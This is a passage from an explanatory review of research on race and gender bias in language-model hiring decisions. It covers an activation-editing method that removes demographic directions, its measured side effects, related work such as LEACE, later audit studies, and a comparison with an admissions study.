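2. Take the difference between the two averages, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *u*.
3. Find the midpoint *m* between the two groups' average positions along *u*.
4. While the model reads a CV, move every activation *v* to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − m) u.

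If the average position is 3 for White names and 1 for Black names, the edit puts everyone at 2. It applies at every layer and to all text, and it needs no information about the candidate's race or gender. But it requires access to the model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on the four open models.

In realistic prompts, the edit usually reduced the gap to less than 1 point and never left it above 2.5. It also worked when the CV had no name but mentioned an alumni group from a historically Black institution (Howard University or Morehouse College) or from Georgetown or Emory. This is good evidence for the method, because the direction came from invented scenarios and still worked on real CVs with a different signal of race. Earlier work that Karvonen and Marks cite removed only about half of the bias in two smaller models and generalised poorly to new prompts.

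The edit had side effects, which varied by model. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Interview rate before | Interview rate after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.1 points |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.5 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.1 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.7 points |

The edit tested by Karvonen and Marks must have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient in general, though they say that the changes in interview rates mainly reflect the correction of bias. If two equally large groups have rates 12 points apart and the edit moves both to some rate in between, the overall rate changes by at most 6 points. Gemma-3 12B's rate rose by 13.5 points. The study didn't measure who would have been good at the job, so nobody can tell whether the extra interviews went to suitable people.

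Karvonen and Marks's edit is closely related to LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a standard way of deleting a concept from activations is a special case of LEACE when the activations' components are uncorrelated and equally spread out. Real activations do not meet these conditions, and Karvonen and Marks corrected only for differences in spread. Their formula also moves activations along the rescaled direction instead of the line between the two groups' averages, so the averages generally remain slightly different. LEACE's guarantee therefore does not cover the edit, and the evidence for the edit comes from the interview decisions.

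### Later tests of the same claims

Later studies have tested parts of the argument without rerunning the edit, and most support the finding that instructions are unreliable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a preference for women in a Japanese hiring setting, and telling the models to ignore gender did not reduce it in any of five models. Removing the candidate's name, a much simpler remedy than erasure, almost eliminated the preference. Removing names would not always be enough, however. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that models treated anonymised CVs differently because of small cultural details in a Singaporean setting, and asking the models to explain their choices made the disparities slightly larger on average.

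The size of the gap is less certain. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models and found that those from 2024 onwards either had no racial gap or favoured Black candidates, with significant gaps ranging from 0.37 to 3.01 points. The direction matches Karvonen and Marks's result, but the gaps are much smaller than their largest ones. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used CVs from the same collection as Karvonen and Marks and found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups, although internal signals that affected hiring did differ. These results do not contradict Karvonen and Marks, because the gaps in their 2025 study depended heavily on the prompt.

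*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) shows that a model can treat racial groups almost equally and still contain racial information that can change its decisions. Gemma-3 12B approved 32 of 100 applicants with White-associated names and 31 of 100 otherwise identical applicants with Black-associated names. Pushing the activations of the 32 approved applicants strongly towards the average for applicants with Black-associated names in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into rejections. The same push in later layers had little effect, even though the groups' activations differed more there. How easily a probe can detect race in a layer is therefore a poor guide to where an edit will change decisions. Because the push was artificially strong, the result does not mean that race influenced the original decisions.

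### How far the two hiring studies conflict

Isley and colleagues oppose removing gender from embeddings, while Karvonen and Marks recommend removing it from a model's activations. The two studies tested different things.

| | Isley and colleagues | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| What they changed | Inputs for training a new model | Activations of a finished model |
| Source of the bias | Training labels that the researchers altered | Unknown, and dependent on the prompt |
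| Basis for removing gender | Differences between real male and female applicants | Differences between invented texts that signal different groups |
| Measure of success | Paired applications, women's share of places and quality of the class | Paired CVs |

The third row probably matters most. Real applicants of different genders also differ in their courses, jobs and grades, so orthogonalisation removes average differences in qualifications along with gender. Karvonen and Marks designed their scenarios to isolate race and gender, so their direction should contain little information about qualifications. Their edit is meant to make a model give the same answer to two people with the same CV, and there is no reason to expect it to push the model towards equal interview rates for real men and women.

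The last row limits what Karvonen and Marks can claim. In the admissions study, marginalisation had no audit bias but produced a worse class with fewer women. A model that passes the paired-CV test could therefore still undervalue experience that is more common in one group, and the edit would not correct that. The rubric has the same weakness when the labels undervalue something on its list.

Researchers could use the admissions data to compare Karvonen and Marks's edit directly with orthogonalisation and the rubric. They would train an open language model on the biased scores, apply the edit, and measure the quality and gender balance of the class the model selects.
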